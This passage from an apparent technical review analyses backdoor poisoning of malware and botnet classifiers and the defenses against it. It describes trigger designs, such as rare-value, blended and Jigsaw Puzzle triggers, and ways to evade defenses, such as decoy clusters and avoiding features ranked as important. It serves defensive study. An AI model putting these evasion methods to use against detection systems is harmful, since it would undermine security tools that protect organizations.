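The two papers also describe different clean sets. The 2021 paper required only a small, labeled, clean set. In 2024, Severi and colleagues discussed sets drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and found that a repair method sometimes failed even with a set a tenth the size of the training data. An antivirus company could easily have a few hundred vetted files but lack a representative set of 60,000.

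Neither paper includes data on what companies actually hold. The 2021 claim is believable for small sets at large companies, mainly because people from such a company helped write the paper. For sets of thousands of files, the 2024 argument is stronger, because the cost of expert checking rises with every file.

### A large vendor, a start-up and a hospital

How well the five conditions hold depends on who trains the classifier. The table compares a large antivirus company, a start-up that buys its training data from a feed, and a hospital that trains a detector for its own computers. The entries are judgments based on the evidence above, since no study has compared such organizations directly.

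| Condition | Large vendor | Start-up | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has data of its own | Yes, from analysts, incidents and telemetry | Very little until it has customers | Yes, from its own computers |
| Keeps attackers out | For some files, but not for telemetry in general | Not for files from the feed | For newly installed computers, but not for those in daily use |
| Has independent labels | Where its analysts reached their own verdicts | Only if it pays experts | Probably not for malware |
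| Data resembles the training set | Partly | Yes for files from the feed, but those may be poisoned | Yes for harmless software |
| Has enough | Yes for most uses, if it keeps paying analysts | Perhaps a few hundred files | Plenty of harmless files, little malware |

The large vendor comes closest to the defender in the 2021 paper, but it shouldn't treat all its internal data as equally clean. Files that analysts examined in detail deserve more trust than files that arrived through telemetry. If the company stores both together without recording where each came from, it can't tell which files were vetted.

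The start-up has to choose between files that resemble its training data and files that are hard to poison. A random sample from the feed would be about as poisoned as the feed, and software collected directly from publishers would lack the variety the start-up bought the feed to get. The start-up could afford to have an expert check 250 files from the feed, which would take about 42 hours. Those checked files might be enough to judge whether a suspicious group of files is real software, but not to repair a classifier.

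The hospital may have a better clean set than the start-up. It needs to recognize only the software its own staff use, and it can copy much of that from newly installed computers before connecting them to the network. It would have few examples of malware and would probably have to get more from public collections with antivirus labels. Severi and colleagues consider this shortage common in security. But the poison in a clean-label backdoor attack is among the harmless files, where the hospital's own data is strongest. At least one repair method, PBP, can also work with a clean set that contains very little malware. Finding someone with the time and skill to use the data would be harder for the hospital than getting it.

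## Knowing which features the attacker will target

Severi and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the attacker will target the most relevant features. This is the weakest of three levels of knowledge a defender can have about an attacker's plan.

| What the defender knows | Example | What the defender can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's preference | The trigger uses features that strongly influence the classifier | Estimate which features those are and look for odd groups of files there |
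| The feature list | The trigger lies within these 32 features | Ignore the other 2,319 features |
| The trigger | The trigger sets these features to these values | Search for files with those values and delete them |

An attacker who picks 8 of EMBER's 2,351 features has about 2 × 10²² combinations to choose from. If the defender has a list of 32 features that includes all eight, about 10.5 million combinations remain. A defender who knows the trigger can find the poison with a database query. For instance, one trigger that Severi and colleagues wrote into real Windows files included a size of 1,202,385 bytes, 279 web addresses and a compile date in September 2011, and hardly any ordinary file would match all three.

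In the 2021 paper, the defender knows only the attacker's preference and has to estimate the feature list. A real defender would rarely know the trigger. In a talk on malware backdoors, Nguyen (2025) said these attacks are hard to detect partly because the defender doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's target.

### Measuring a feature's influence

Feature importance is a score for how much a feature influences a model's decisions. In a decision-tree classifier, it depends on how many of the splits use the feature and how cleanly those splits separate malware from benign files. Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that works on any type of model. For each file x, SHAP divides the classifier's output among the M features:

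logit(x) = φ₀ + φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … + φ_M(x).

Here φ₀ is a baseline that is the same for every file, and φⱼ(x) is the contribution of feature j. Positive contributions push the classifier toward malware, and negative ones toward benign. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts the total into a probability that the file is malware.

Suppose the baseline is 0, a file's size contributes +3, its number of sections −1 and its compile date −0.5. The total is 1.5, which gives an 82% probability of malware. If the attacker changes the size so that it contributes −1 instead, the total falls to −2.5 and the probability to 8%. Changing a feature whose contribution is always close to zero would barely affect the probability.

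To rank features across a dataset, one can add up each feature's contributions to all the files. A signed sum shows which class the feature favors, while a sum of absolute values shows its overall influence. A feature that contributes +2 to half the files and −2 to the other half has a signed sum of zero, although it matters a great deal to every file.

A trigger has to outweigh all the other evidence that a file is malware, so Severi and colleagues argue that an attacker should choose features that strongly influence the classifier's decision. The attacker can give those features values that the classifier has little evidence about, so that a small amount of poison is enough to associate them with benign software, or choose values that the classifier already associates with benign software and strengthen the association.

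### Three filters against three triggers

The 2021 paper tested its defenses on EMBER at its usual 1% poisoning rate, or 6,000 files, with triggers limited to the 17 features that the researchers' tool could alter. There were three kinds of trigger:

- The rare-value trigger gives influential features values that very few files have.
- The weak-evidence trigger gives influential features common values that don't point clearly to either class.
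- The blended trigger copies a combination found in real benign software. The attacker picks a feature and a common value that both lean benign, keeps only the files that have that value, and repeats the process on those files.

With the blending method, hundreds or thousands of real files matched the whole combination, even for triggers of up to 32 features, but with the other two methods, none matched after three or four features.

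The researchers then ran three filters using only the 32 most important features. Two were the spectral and clustering filters described earlier. The third, Isolation Forest, repeatedly splits the files in two, using a random feature and cut-off each time, until each file is alone. Unusual files tend to be alone after a few splits. Severi and colleagues thought this might expose the poisoned files, which resemble one another much more than benign files do.

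The table shows results for LightGBM, the decision-tree classifier. The last two columns give the share of triggered malware the classifier caught before filtering and after retraining on the filtered data.

| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned files removed, of 6,000 | Other benign files removed | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-value | Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 59% | 74% |
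| Rare-value | Spectral | 962 | 45,000 | 59% | 71% |
| Rare-value | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 59% | 99% |
| Weak-evidence | Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 56% | 71% |
| Weak-evidence | Spectral | 961 | 44,999 | 56% | 67% |
| Weak-evidence | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 56% | 99% |
| Blended | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 83% | 84% |
| Blended | Spectral | 328 | 45,000 | 83% | 79% |
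| Blended | Isolation Forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83% | 84% |

Isolation Forest removed every poisoned file for two of the triggers, along with less than 4% of the benign files. Against the blended trigger, it did no better than deleting files at random, removing about 3% of both the poisoned files and the other benign files. Clustering did worse than random against that trigger, removing 27% of the poisoned files and 38% of the other benign ones.

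The results for the neural network were similar. Isolation Forest again removed all 6,000 poisoned files for the first two triggers, but only 175 for the blended one. After spectral filtering, the network detected 97% of malware with the blended trigger, up from 85%, but here too the filter had removed poisoned and clean files at about the same rate.

The blended trigger was harder to find but less useful to the attacker. It got 17% of the malware past LightGBM, compared with 41% for the rare-value trigger and 44% for the weak-evidence trigger.

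Isolation Forest depended on the short list of 32 features. When Severi and colleagues ran it on all 2,351 features, it found about 1% of the poison. In similar tests using all features, it found none of the poison in Android apps and 12.5% in PDFs. A random split among 2,351 features uses one of the trigger's 17 features less than 1% of the time. If ten of those 17 were on the short list, a random split among the 32 would use one of them 31% of the time.

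The paper doesn't report how many of the trigger's features were among the 32. Some must have been, or Isolation Forest could not have found the poison using those 32. But they were in the trigger because the tool could alter them, so the experiment is a better test against an attacker with little choice of features than against one who targets the most relevant ones.

### Estimating the list from contaminated data

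A defender could use the clean set, which the three filters apparently ignored, to identify important features. Severi and colleagues don't say which model their importance scores came from. If it was a classifier trained on clean data, the filters were given a better list of important features than a real defender could count on having.

A defender who has only the contaminated training set would have to compute feature importance on a model that may already contain the backdoor. This might help, since a backdoored classifier relies on the trigger's features, which could therefore rank higher. But the ranking adds up contributions across all the files, and the trigger affects only those that carry it. Suppose a feature contributes −5 to each poisoned file and nothing to the others. With 6,000 poisoned files out of 600,000, its average contribution has a magnitude of 0.05, which might be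 enough to put it on the list of important features. With 30 poisoned files, the magnitude is 0.00025, and the feature would not stand out.

Training a separate model on trusted files would avoid this problem, but a small set gives a less reliable ranking. In the attack experiments, when the attacker computed importance on a random 20% of the training data, the classifier's accuracy on triggered malware differed by only about 4% from the result with the full data. A defender might therefore get a good ranking from the same amount, but 20% of EMBER is 120,000 files, far more than most companies could vet.

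The defender may not need to know what kind of model the attacker used. A trigger designed using the neural network still cut LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware by about 82% when 1% of the training data was poisoned, which suggests that the two models rely on some of the same features.

### Attackers who ignore the ranking

An attacker who expects the defender to look at the most important features can choose others. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, argue that choosing less important features can make the attack stronger. The classifier can learn to treat a rare feature value as benign without making more mistakes elsewhere, whereas a common value appears in many other files that the classifier must still classify correctly, which weakens the effect of the poison.

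They found suitable features with a measure called the variation ratio:

VR = 1 − f/N,

where N is the number of files and f is the number that have the feature's most common value. If 95 out of 100 files have the same value, the ratio is 0.05, which leaves very few files spread over all the other values. The trigger takes its value from the emptiest part of the range. The attacker also puts it into benign files that look unusual for their class, since the classifier can't easily explain those files without using the trigger.

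In a test on Android apps, 100 poisoned apps cut a neural network's detection of triggered malware to 0.045%. Tian and colleagues report that even after poisoning, the trigger's features stayed outside the 100 most benign-leaning features. A defender who searched only the top 32 of that ranking would have missed all of them. Because the features were ranked by how benign-leaning they were rather than by overall importance, the result doesn't completely rule out that the kind of list used in 2021 would have included some of them.

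Tian and colleagues also tried Isolation Forest, which removed none of the 100 poisoned apps. In a separate test on Windows files, it removed 6,839 clean files but none of the 30 poisoned ones. They describe using default settings and don't mention restricting the filter to a short list of important features. Isolation Forest had also failed in the 2021 tests when it used every feature, so the new results don't show whether such a list would have helped.

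Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, don't rank features by importance at all. Their attacker wants to protect one family of Android malware and doesn't care about anyone else's. An optimization program searches for a small set of features that meets three conditions in the poisoned classifier:

- malware from the chosen family counts as benign when it carries the trigger;
- other malware that carries the trigger still counts as malware;
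- benign apps that carry the trigger still count as benign.

The program alternates between adjusting the trigger and retraining a local copy of the classifier. The triggers it found used between 17 and 47 of 10,000 features. With about 100 poisoned apps, or 0.1% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time for seven of the ten families tested. The trigger also protected between 9% and 66% of other malware, so the attack was not always selective.

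Yang and colleagues tested how well a defense called MNTD detects these attacks. MNTD trains many clean and many backdoored models, then trains another model to tell them apart. Its score is the chance that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. MNTD scored 0.86 on Android apps and 0.92 on Windows files against the stealthiest version of the 2021 attack, but about 0.5 against *Jigsaw Puzzle*.

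Yang and colleagues widened the range of features that the trigger could use in a version of the attack that works in real apps, to make the trigger less predictable. Adding code to an app also changes other features, and these side effects made the attack slightly easier to detect, though it still evaded MNTD. They did not test a filter restricted to a short list of important features, but an attacker with thousands of usable features can avoid any 32-feature list they can predict.

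### Windows files leave attackers less choice

An attacker who modifies existing programs can use only the features they can change without breaking the file. Most EMBER features come from hashing, which combines many pieces of information into a fixed number of counts, so they are hard to control. Severi and colleagues left those out and had 35 features they could edit directly. Some of these depend on one another. For example, adding a writable section to a file also increases the total number of sections. They then removed features that depended on more than one other feature, which left 17.

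The choice is much wider for some other file types.

| File type | Features in the data | What the researchers could edit |
|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | 2,351 | 35, of which they used 16 or 17 |
| PDFs | 135 | 35, of which 30 worked reliably in the 2021 tests |
| Android apps | 1,507 after feature selection | All of them, though Tian and colleagues used only the 953 that describe app components |

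A defender can work out the Windows list from the file format alone. This is more reliable than guessing what an attacker prefers, because it concerns what the attacker can do. It also doesn't depend on a trained model, so poison can't distort it.

For the Windows attack with 30 poisoned files, Tian and colleagues used 16 features, almost the same as the 17 from 2021 but without file size. The new triggers worked better mainly because they used rarer values. They cut a neural network's detection of triggered malware to 0.02%, but were much less effective when transferred to LightGBM. A defender who ignored importance and searched the editable features would have been examining the right ones.

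This limit also helped MNTD. To prepare it for Windows files, Tian and colleagues trained 2,304 clean models and 2,304 backdoored ones, whose triggers altered between 4 and 32 of the 35 editable features. The detector scored 0.84 on models containing the new backdoor. On Android apps, which offer many more features to choose from, it scored 0.53, about as well as guessing. The models trained for this defense used 2% of the clean training data (12,000 files for EMBER), so a defender using MNTD needs a substantial clean set as well as some idea of where the trigger might be.

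The list of 17 features covers only what one general-purpose tool can change, and an attacker who writes new software may control many more. The list also doesn't solve the problem of the blended trigger, which used only these features but gave them values that occur together in real software.

### When part of the trigger is enough

Knowing even part of the trigger can help a defender a lot. Neural Cleanse, a defense meant to reconstruct a trigger from a trained model, at first failed against the attack by Tian and colleagues. On Windows data it returned 37 features, none of which belonged to the real trigger.

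Tian and colleagues then removed rare values from the data by replacing extreme values with less extreme ones, dividing some features into ranges, and merging any range that held less than 8% of the files with a neighboring range. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary files remained above 99%, though its false-alarm rate rose from 0.48% to 0.74%. They assumed the attacker knew about the change and designed a trigger for the new data. With 2,000 poisoned files, the classifier caught 41% of triggered malware, whereas 30 poisoned files had been enough to defeat the original classifier.

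On the changed data, Neural Cleanse found six of the trigger's 16 features and three wrong ones. The researchers added all nine to 6,000 malware files, kept the malware labels, and fine-tuned the classifier on 60,000 clean files that included these. Detection of triggered malware rose to 97%, and accuracy on ordinary files was 98.7%. Fine-tuning without the reconstructed features did not remove the backdoor. The method also worked on Android apps, where Neural Cleanse found five correct features and two wrong ones.

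This defender started with no knowledge of the trigger but had far more clean data than most companies could check. Removing rare values also assumes that the attacker will use them. The blended trigger uses common values, so removing rare ones would offer no obvious protection against it.

### Why every defense needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a defender who knows nothing about the structure of the data or the attack can't tell a backdoor from a natural feature. In their example, an attacker pastes hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and leaves the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on those photographs becomes more likely to label any animal with a hat as a cat.

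Every altered photograph is a plausible picture of a cat in a hat, with the correct label, and an honest photographer could have contributed a similar set. A detection program given only the pictures and labels would have to treat both datasets the same way, so it would either wrongly flag the honest dataset or miss the attack.

Some triggers exist without any poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball". Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* and found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in each model. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed one model's classification of 90% of them. Tao and colleagues attribute most natural backdoors to the composition of the training data. Existing scanners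 found at most 65 of the 315. Even with a scanner that found every backdoor, the defender would still have to work out whether an attacker had planted any.

The blended trigger is also partly a natural backdoor. When Tian and colleagues reproduced it with 16 freely chosen features, a neural network trained on clean data detected only 19% of the malware that carried it. Deleting every poisoned file would not have removed this weakness, because the classifier had already learned from real benign software to associate that combination of features with benign files.

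In classical statistics, a defender can often identify outliers because the clean data follows a known pattern, such as a bell curve. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable description of natural images. They identify four kinds of assumption that existing defenses make instead, often implicitly.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples look different inside the network | An attacker who knows the defense can make them look alike |
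| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
| Poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean ones | Some clean-label poison does help |
| Common features are enough to classify the clean data well | Many useful features appear in only a few samples |

The defender in *SCR* knows nothing about the trigger, but the method assumes that the trigger shifts a group of samples in a common direction.

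### Treating the trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define strength by how quickly a model learns a feature. Let g(k) be the model's average output on samples that have the feature when the training data contains k other samples with it. A higher output means more confidence in the label the sample carries. The strength of the feature is then

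s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or the effect of adding one more sample.

Before poisoning, the trigger should have little effect, so g(0) is low. If the attack works with p poisoned samples, g(p) must be high, so the output has to rise quickly somewhere between 0 and p. If it rises from −4 to 6, each poisoned sample adds 0.02 on average when there are 500 of them and 0.33 when there are 30. By this measure, an attack that needs less poison has a stronger trigger.

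The 2021 assumption differs because importance adds up a feature's influence over the whole dataset. A trigger carried by 30 files can have very low importance and very high strength. An attacker gives up little by avoiding important features, but reducing a trigger's strength requires more poison or lowers the success rate.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better backdoor, so a defense would have no reason to single out the trigger. But a company that wants to know whether someone has attacked it still has a reason to distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. Deleting examples that contain a strong natural feature could also remove legitimate software from the company's training data.

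To test the assumption, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks, four of which were clean-label. They used these models to estimate how much each training image affects the output on every other image, and checked whether the strength of the trigger separated the poisoned images from the rest. It separated them almost perfectly for seven of the eight attacks.

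In the remaining case, 5% of the data was poisoned, and half of the poison was enough for the attack to work fully. Adding more had no effect, so the measured strength was close to zero. The separation was almost perfect when the researchers trained on random samples of 30% of the data instead. A real defender wouldn't know the poisoning rate and would have to try several sample sizes.

The actual defense doesn't know which images are poisoned. It searches for groups of images that strongly raise the model's output on one another, scores each image by how often it appears in such groups, and deletes the 10% with the highest scores. Khaddaj and colleagues deleted 20% for the saturated attack. Across the eight attacks, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76% before the defense and from 83% to 85% after retraining. Accuracy on clean images fell by roughly 1.5 to 3.5 percentage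 points.

The method would take a malware company a lot of computing time. Even if each model took only a minute to train, training 100,000 models would keep one machine busy for ten weeks. Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method only on small images, so their results don't show whether triggers are the strongest features in malware data. That assumption looks doubtful for the blended trigger, which can have a large effect before any poisoning and gains less from each poisoned file.

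### How far the argument supports foresight

The hat example shows that a defender needs some information besides the contaminated data. It doesn't show that this information must be about which features the attacker chooses, and it doesn't support the claim that attackers choose the most relevant ones. A clean set is also information about the structure of the data. So is a record of who submitted each file, because an attacker's uploads might come from a few new accounts while genuine files with the same features came from many sources over several years.

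A clean set and knowledge of the targeted features can make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose a blended trigger matches 3,000 genuine benign files and the attacker adds 6,000 poisoned ones. The trigger then matches 9,000 of 300,000 benign files, or 3%. In a representative clean set of 1,000 benign files, it would match about ten, or 1%. The defender could see that the trigger was three times as common in the feed as in the clean set. The targeted features alone would not show which of the 9,000 files were poisoned, but the defender could delete them all and lose only 1% of the genuine benign files.

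To make this comparison, the defender would first have to find the combination of features among an enormous number of possibilities. A short feature list makes that search much easier, whether it comes from importance scores or from the limits of the file format. In their 2024 defense, Severi and colleagues again narrowed the search, to sets of 4 and 16 features, but did not use the clean set.

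## Defenses that give up the clean set

A defender with no clean set still needs some data to compare the rest against. Severi and colleagues' 2024 defense builds this reference set from the contaminated training data. It relies on two properties of clean-label attacks on security classifiers: all the poison carries a benign label, and the trigger probably uses features that strongly influence the classifier.

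### Growing a clean set from the largest cluster

Severi and colleagues tested the defense on the Neris botnet detector, which they had also used to test Selective Amnesia. Each sample summarizes 30 seconds of network traffic in about 1,100 features, such as the number of connections of each type and the size of the largest packet. The training set has about 143,000 samples.

The defense has six steps:

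1. Train a decision tree, rank the features by how well they separate the two classes, and keep only the top few. Severi and colleagues kept 4 of the 1,100 traffic features.
2. Group the benign samples with OPTICS, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and works out the number of clusters by itself.
3. Treat the largest cluster as clean, and train a model on it together with every sample labeled malicious.
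4. Compute the model's average loss on each remaining cluster, add the clusters with the lowest loss to the clean data, and train again. Each round adds 5% of the clusters.
5. Stop when the clean data includes 80% of the clusters.
6. Discard the samples in the other clusters or "patch" them, then train the final model. Patching means overwriting a sample's most important features with values drawn from the clean clusters.

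Using only a few features makes the poison easier to find. Poisoned samples have similar values for the trigger's features but differ on most others. Across 1,100 features, those differences would hide the similarity. If the four remaining features include some of the trigger's, the poisoned samples form a few dense clusters.

The loss then ranks the clusters. With the usual log loss, a benign cluster C has the average loss

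L(C) = (1/|C|) · Σ_{x∈C} −log(1 − f(x)),

where f(x) is the model's estimate of the probability that x is malicious. A sample that the model considers 10% likely to be malicious adds 0.1 to the sum, and one that it considers 90% likely adds 2.3. The early models have seen plenty of malicious traffic but no trigger, so they should be less sure that triggered samples are benign.

The defense works with any type of classifier, including decision trees, but the defender has to train about 16 models in turn. Severi and colleagues consider this manageable because security classifiers are often small.

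### Results on botnet traffic

Severi and colleagues tested two triggers. The full trigger adds a block of connections to the traffic to change its most important features. The table shows how the defense performed against this trigger when the classifier was a gradient-boosting model, which combines many decision trees. A higher F1 score is better.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defense | Attack success after discarding | Attack success after patching | F1 after discarding | F1 after patching |
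|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0% | 0% | 85.9% | 90.6% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 11.0% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 95.4% | 93.4% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 87.1% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0% | 11.0% | 96.5% | 95.3% |

Discarding the suspicious clusters almost eliminated the attack but also removed unusual genuine traffic. Severi and colleagues recommend patching for defenders who want to lose less accuracy and can accept a slightly weaker defense. Patching gave a higher F1 score at only two of the five poisoning rates, so its main advantage is consistency, with an F1 score that never fell below 90%.

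The classifier wrongly flagged between 0.02% and 0.21% of benign samples after discarding, and at most 0.08% after patching. If a computer produces one sample every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, a rate of 0.21% means about six false alarms a day.

The defense did much worse on neural networks. Between 11% and 32% of the poison remained in the data the defense accepted as clean. The F1 score was 46% to 65%, and the false-alarm rate was 0.8% to 1.6%, or 24 to 47 false alarms a day for the same computer. These scores don't show how much of the problem came from the defense and how much from the network. But the paper's claim that the method keeps models useful is based on the gradient-boosting results.

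The stealthier "generated" trigger uses a statistical model of normal traffic to choose connections that plausibly occur together. Between 31% and 65% of its poisoned samples got past the defense on gradient boosting. At a 5% poisoning rate, about 4,700 of 7,152 remained in the training data. Severi and colleagues point out that this trigger is less effective to begin with, so the attack has limited success even when much of the poison gets through. On neural networks, the trigger causes mistakes even without poisoning, and filtering the training data can't prevent those.

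Other filters that don't use a clean set found almost none of the poison in the same data. The 1,000 samples that spectral signatures removed from a neural network's training set included about 5 of 714 poisoned samples in one test and 54 of 7,152 in another. Random deletion would have removed about 5 and 50. Activation clustering, which groups samples by the network's internal responses, never identified the poison. The clusters it flagged as suspicious contained only 20 to 100 samples.

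### From traffic to malware files

Severi and colleagues also tested the defense on malware classifiers in 2024 and concluded that it can mitigate attacks on both kinds of data. The version they published at a military communications conference in October 2025 covers only botnet traffic.

The method's starting point is riskier with malware datasets than with network traffic. Normal network traffic is repetitive, so it probably forms the largest cluster, but benign software is much more varied. The 2021 attack poisoned 6,000 of the 300,000 benign files, and with a fixed trigger those files would all have had the same values for the trigger's features. If OPTICS put them in one cluster and split the clean software into clusters of fewer than 6,000 files each, the largest cluster would be the poisoned one, and the defense's first model would learn the backdoor.

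By contrast, many genuine programs share the blended trigger's combination of feature values, so the poisoned files would probably be clustered with them. Those values are also associated with benign files, so the cluster would have a low loss and the defense would accept it early. The generated trigger may have succeeded against the traffic defense for a similar reason.

### What takes the place of the clean set

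The defense relies on four assumptions instead of vetted files. Severi and colleagues describe how an attacker might get around three of these assumptions, but they only reason about how well the attacks would work and don't test them.

**The largest cluster is clean.** An attacker could break this assumption by placing some of the poison in that cluster. Severi and colleagues think this would be difficult, because the attacker would have to estimate which regions of the training data are densest and still make the trigger work there. They add that existing stealthy attacks don't aim for dense regions. However, the blended trigger already comes close to putting poison in the largest cluster.

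A small amount of poison in the largest cluster could do a lot of damage, because a model trained on a few triggered samples with benign labels may become more confident that other triggered samples are benign. Their loss would then fall, and the defense would accept them sooner.

**The defense assumes that samples labeled malicious are clean.** It adds all of them to the training data at the start and never checks them. This assumption is reasonable for a clean-label attack meant to hide malware, because all the poison has benign labels. But the attack on antivirus labels described earlier can also get harmless files labeled as malware, even on VirusTotal, and the defense would add those files directly to its trusted data.

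The defense has a better chance against malware with a false benign label. It would cluster these files along with other samples, and their loss should be high because they resemble the genuine malware in the training set.

The poison ends up in the last 20% of clusters only if the poisoned clusters are few and have a higher loss than most others. An attacker could spread the poison across many clusters by using several different triggers. Severi and colleagues expect this to weaken the attack, because each trigger would appear less often in the classifier's training data.

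The attacker could instead add decoys, clusters of strange samples with an even higher loss than the poison. If there are N clusters, including the poisoned ones, and the attacker adds m decoys, the defense rejects 20% of N + m. Decoys can fill all the rejected places if m ≥ 0.2(N + m), or m ≥ N/4, which is 100 decoys for 400 original clusters. Severi and colleagues accept that this is easier than the other attacks, but say it would require changing so much of the training set that the attack would no longer be stealthy. The size of that change depends on how small a cluster can be. If 20 samples were enough, 100 decoys would take only 2,000 samples, or about 1.4% of the botnet training set.

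The 80% threshold is also an assumption. Severi and colleagues chose it because it worked well in their experiments, where they knew which samples were poisoned. A company doesn't know this, so it can't choose its threshold the same way. With an 80% threshold, it would also reject 20% of its clusters even when nobody had attacked it.

**The defense assumes that the trigger uses the most important features.** If an attacker chose other features, the poisoned samples would be scattered across many clusters, because the four features used for clustering would be unrelated to the trigger. Severi and colleagues argue that an attacker would have trouble finding enough controllable features among the less important ones, and that using them would probably weaken the attack. This is plausible for Windows files, where few features are easy to edit, but less convincing for Android apps, where Tian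 and colleagues built a strong attack from features outside the 100 most benign-leaning ones.

### Voting instead of searching for poison

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the poison's effect without trying to identify it. They divide the training set into k parts, train a separate classifier on each, and have the classifiers vote on every new input. A hash function maps each sample to a fixed number that determines its part. Adding or removing one sample therefore affects only one part and can change at most one vote.

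If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, each changed vote can reduce the lead by at most two. The prediction is therefore certain to stay the same when the number of samples that the attacker adds or removes, r, satisfies

2r < n₁ − n₂.

Suppose 50 classifiers vote 35 to 15, a lead of 20. Nine poisoned samples cannot change the result, whatever they contain, but ten could produce a tie.

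This guarantee requires no clean set, no knowledge of the trigger and no assumption about which features the attacker prefers. It holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. *Deep Partition Aggregation* guaranteed predictions for at least half the CIFAR-10 test images against nine inserted images. On MNIST, a simpler collection of handwritten digits, it did the same against more than 500.

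Nine images are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The 2021 malware attack used 6,000 poisoned files, so a guarantee against it would require a lead of more than 12,000 votes. Even if every classifier agreed, the company would need more than 12,000 classifiers, each trained on about 50 of the 600,000 files. A guarantee against the 30-file attack by Tian and colleagues is more realistic. It would take 61 classifiers in complete agreement, each trained on about 9,800 files. But the classifiers would disagree on difficult files, which include many of the files that matter most to the company.

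Voting might still stop some attacks that the guarantee doesn't cover. But when many files are poisoned, the hash function spreads them over all the parts. With 250 parts and 6,000 poisoned files, each classifier would train on about 2,400 files, 24 of them poisoned, which is the same 1% as before.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by dividing the training set into smaller parts and using each part to train several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires n clean samples, a training set of N samples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If a malware classifier needed 60,000 files to be accurate, a set of 600,000 could tolerate only tens of poisoned files. If the conjecture is true, voting is already within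 a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided its classifiers learn from as little data as possible.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee from voting protects against a backdoor only if the trigger wouldn't work without poisoning. The blended trigger can fail this condition, because it gets some malware past a classifier trained on clean data. For that malware, voting could at best guarantee that poisoning wouldn't change an already wrong answer.

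Severi and colleagues reject certified defenses for security products because the defenses make models much less accurate and the products have strict limits on false alarms. When a defense has several classifiers vote, each one learns from only a fraction of the data, so it may never see many of the rare programs that a company needs its classifier to recognize.

### Keeping the samples that are hard to learn

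Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, look for clean data by tracking how unsure a neural network is about each sample during training. Their method, ABCS, selects the samples about which the network stays unsure longest. These form a coreset, a subset of the training data that can train a model about as well as the whole set. Networks usually learn a trigger quickly and then become very confident about every sample that contains it, so the poisoned samples tend to be left out.

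The method measures uncertainty by entropy:

H(x) = −Σ_c p(c|x) · log p(c|x),

where p(c|x) is the probability the network gives to class c for sample x. With two classes, a 99% to 1% prediction has an entropy of 0.06, and a 60% to 40% prediction has an entropy of 0.67. Poisoned samples can look uncertain in any one epoch, so the method averages the entropy over many, after rescaling it in each epoch to run from 0 to 1.

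It works as follows:

1. Train on all the data for 10 epochs. Use the average entropy of the correctly classified samples to decide how many samples to keep.
2. Train on all the data for one more epoch.
3. Make the network partly unlearn the samples with above-average entropy, by training it to be less confident about them. This widens the gap between them and the poison.
4. Record every sample's entropy and add it to the running average. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 40 epochs have passed.
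5. Keep the samples with the highest averages and train a new model on them from scratch.

On CIFAR-10, the method kept around 55% of the images, far more than the roughly 5% that Meta-Sift could safely extract. Between 0% and 0.54% of the selected images were poisoned, depending on the attack, compared with 5% of the original data. Selecting the images and training the new model took about as long as ordinary training.

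#### Against a defense with clean images

Zhao and Wressnegger compared their method with the Adaptively Splitting Defense (ASD), which receives ten clean images per class. ASD uses these images to start splitting the training data into clean and poisoned parts, then updates the split during training. The comparison covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10, one of them clean-label.

| | ASD, with 100 clean images | ABCS, with none |
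|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 8.8% | 1.8% |
| Highest attack success | 34.8% | 5.7% |
| Success of the clean-label attack | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Average accuracy on ordinary images | 93.2% | 94.4% |

Without a defense, the attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time and average accuracy was 94.4%. Most of the gap in attack success comes from A-Blend, which hides different pieces of its trigger in different training images, and WaNet, which slightly warps the image. ASD did nearly as well as ABCS against the clean-label attack.

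These results show that a method without clean images can beat one that has them, but not that clean images are useless, because the two methods also sort the data differently. Zhao and Wressnegger tested five other defenses that use no clean images, and ASD beat all of them, with average attack success under the five ranging from 15% to 44%. They argue that a fixed set of clean images helps less while the network is constantly changing, but they did not test ABCS with the same 100 images added.

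#### When poison is also hard to learn

An attacker could try to make the network learn the poison slowly. Zhao and Wressnegger tried several ways of doing this. When they poisoned the images that the network was most uncertain about, attack success after the defense was between 1% and 12%. When they gave half the poisoned images random labels, success after the defense reached 30% for one attack, but the random labels also cut that attack's success without a defense from nearly 100% to 71%.

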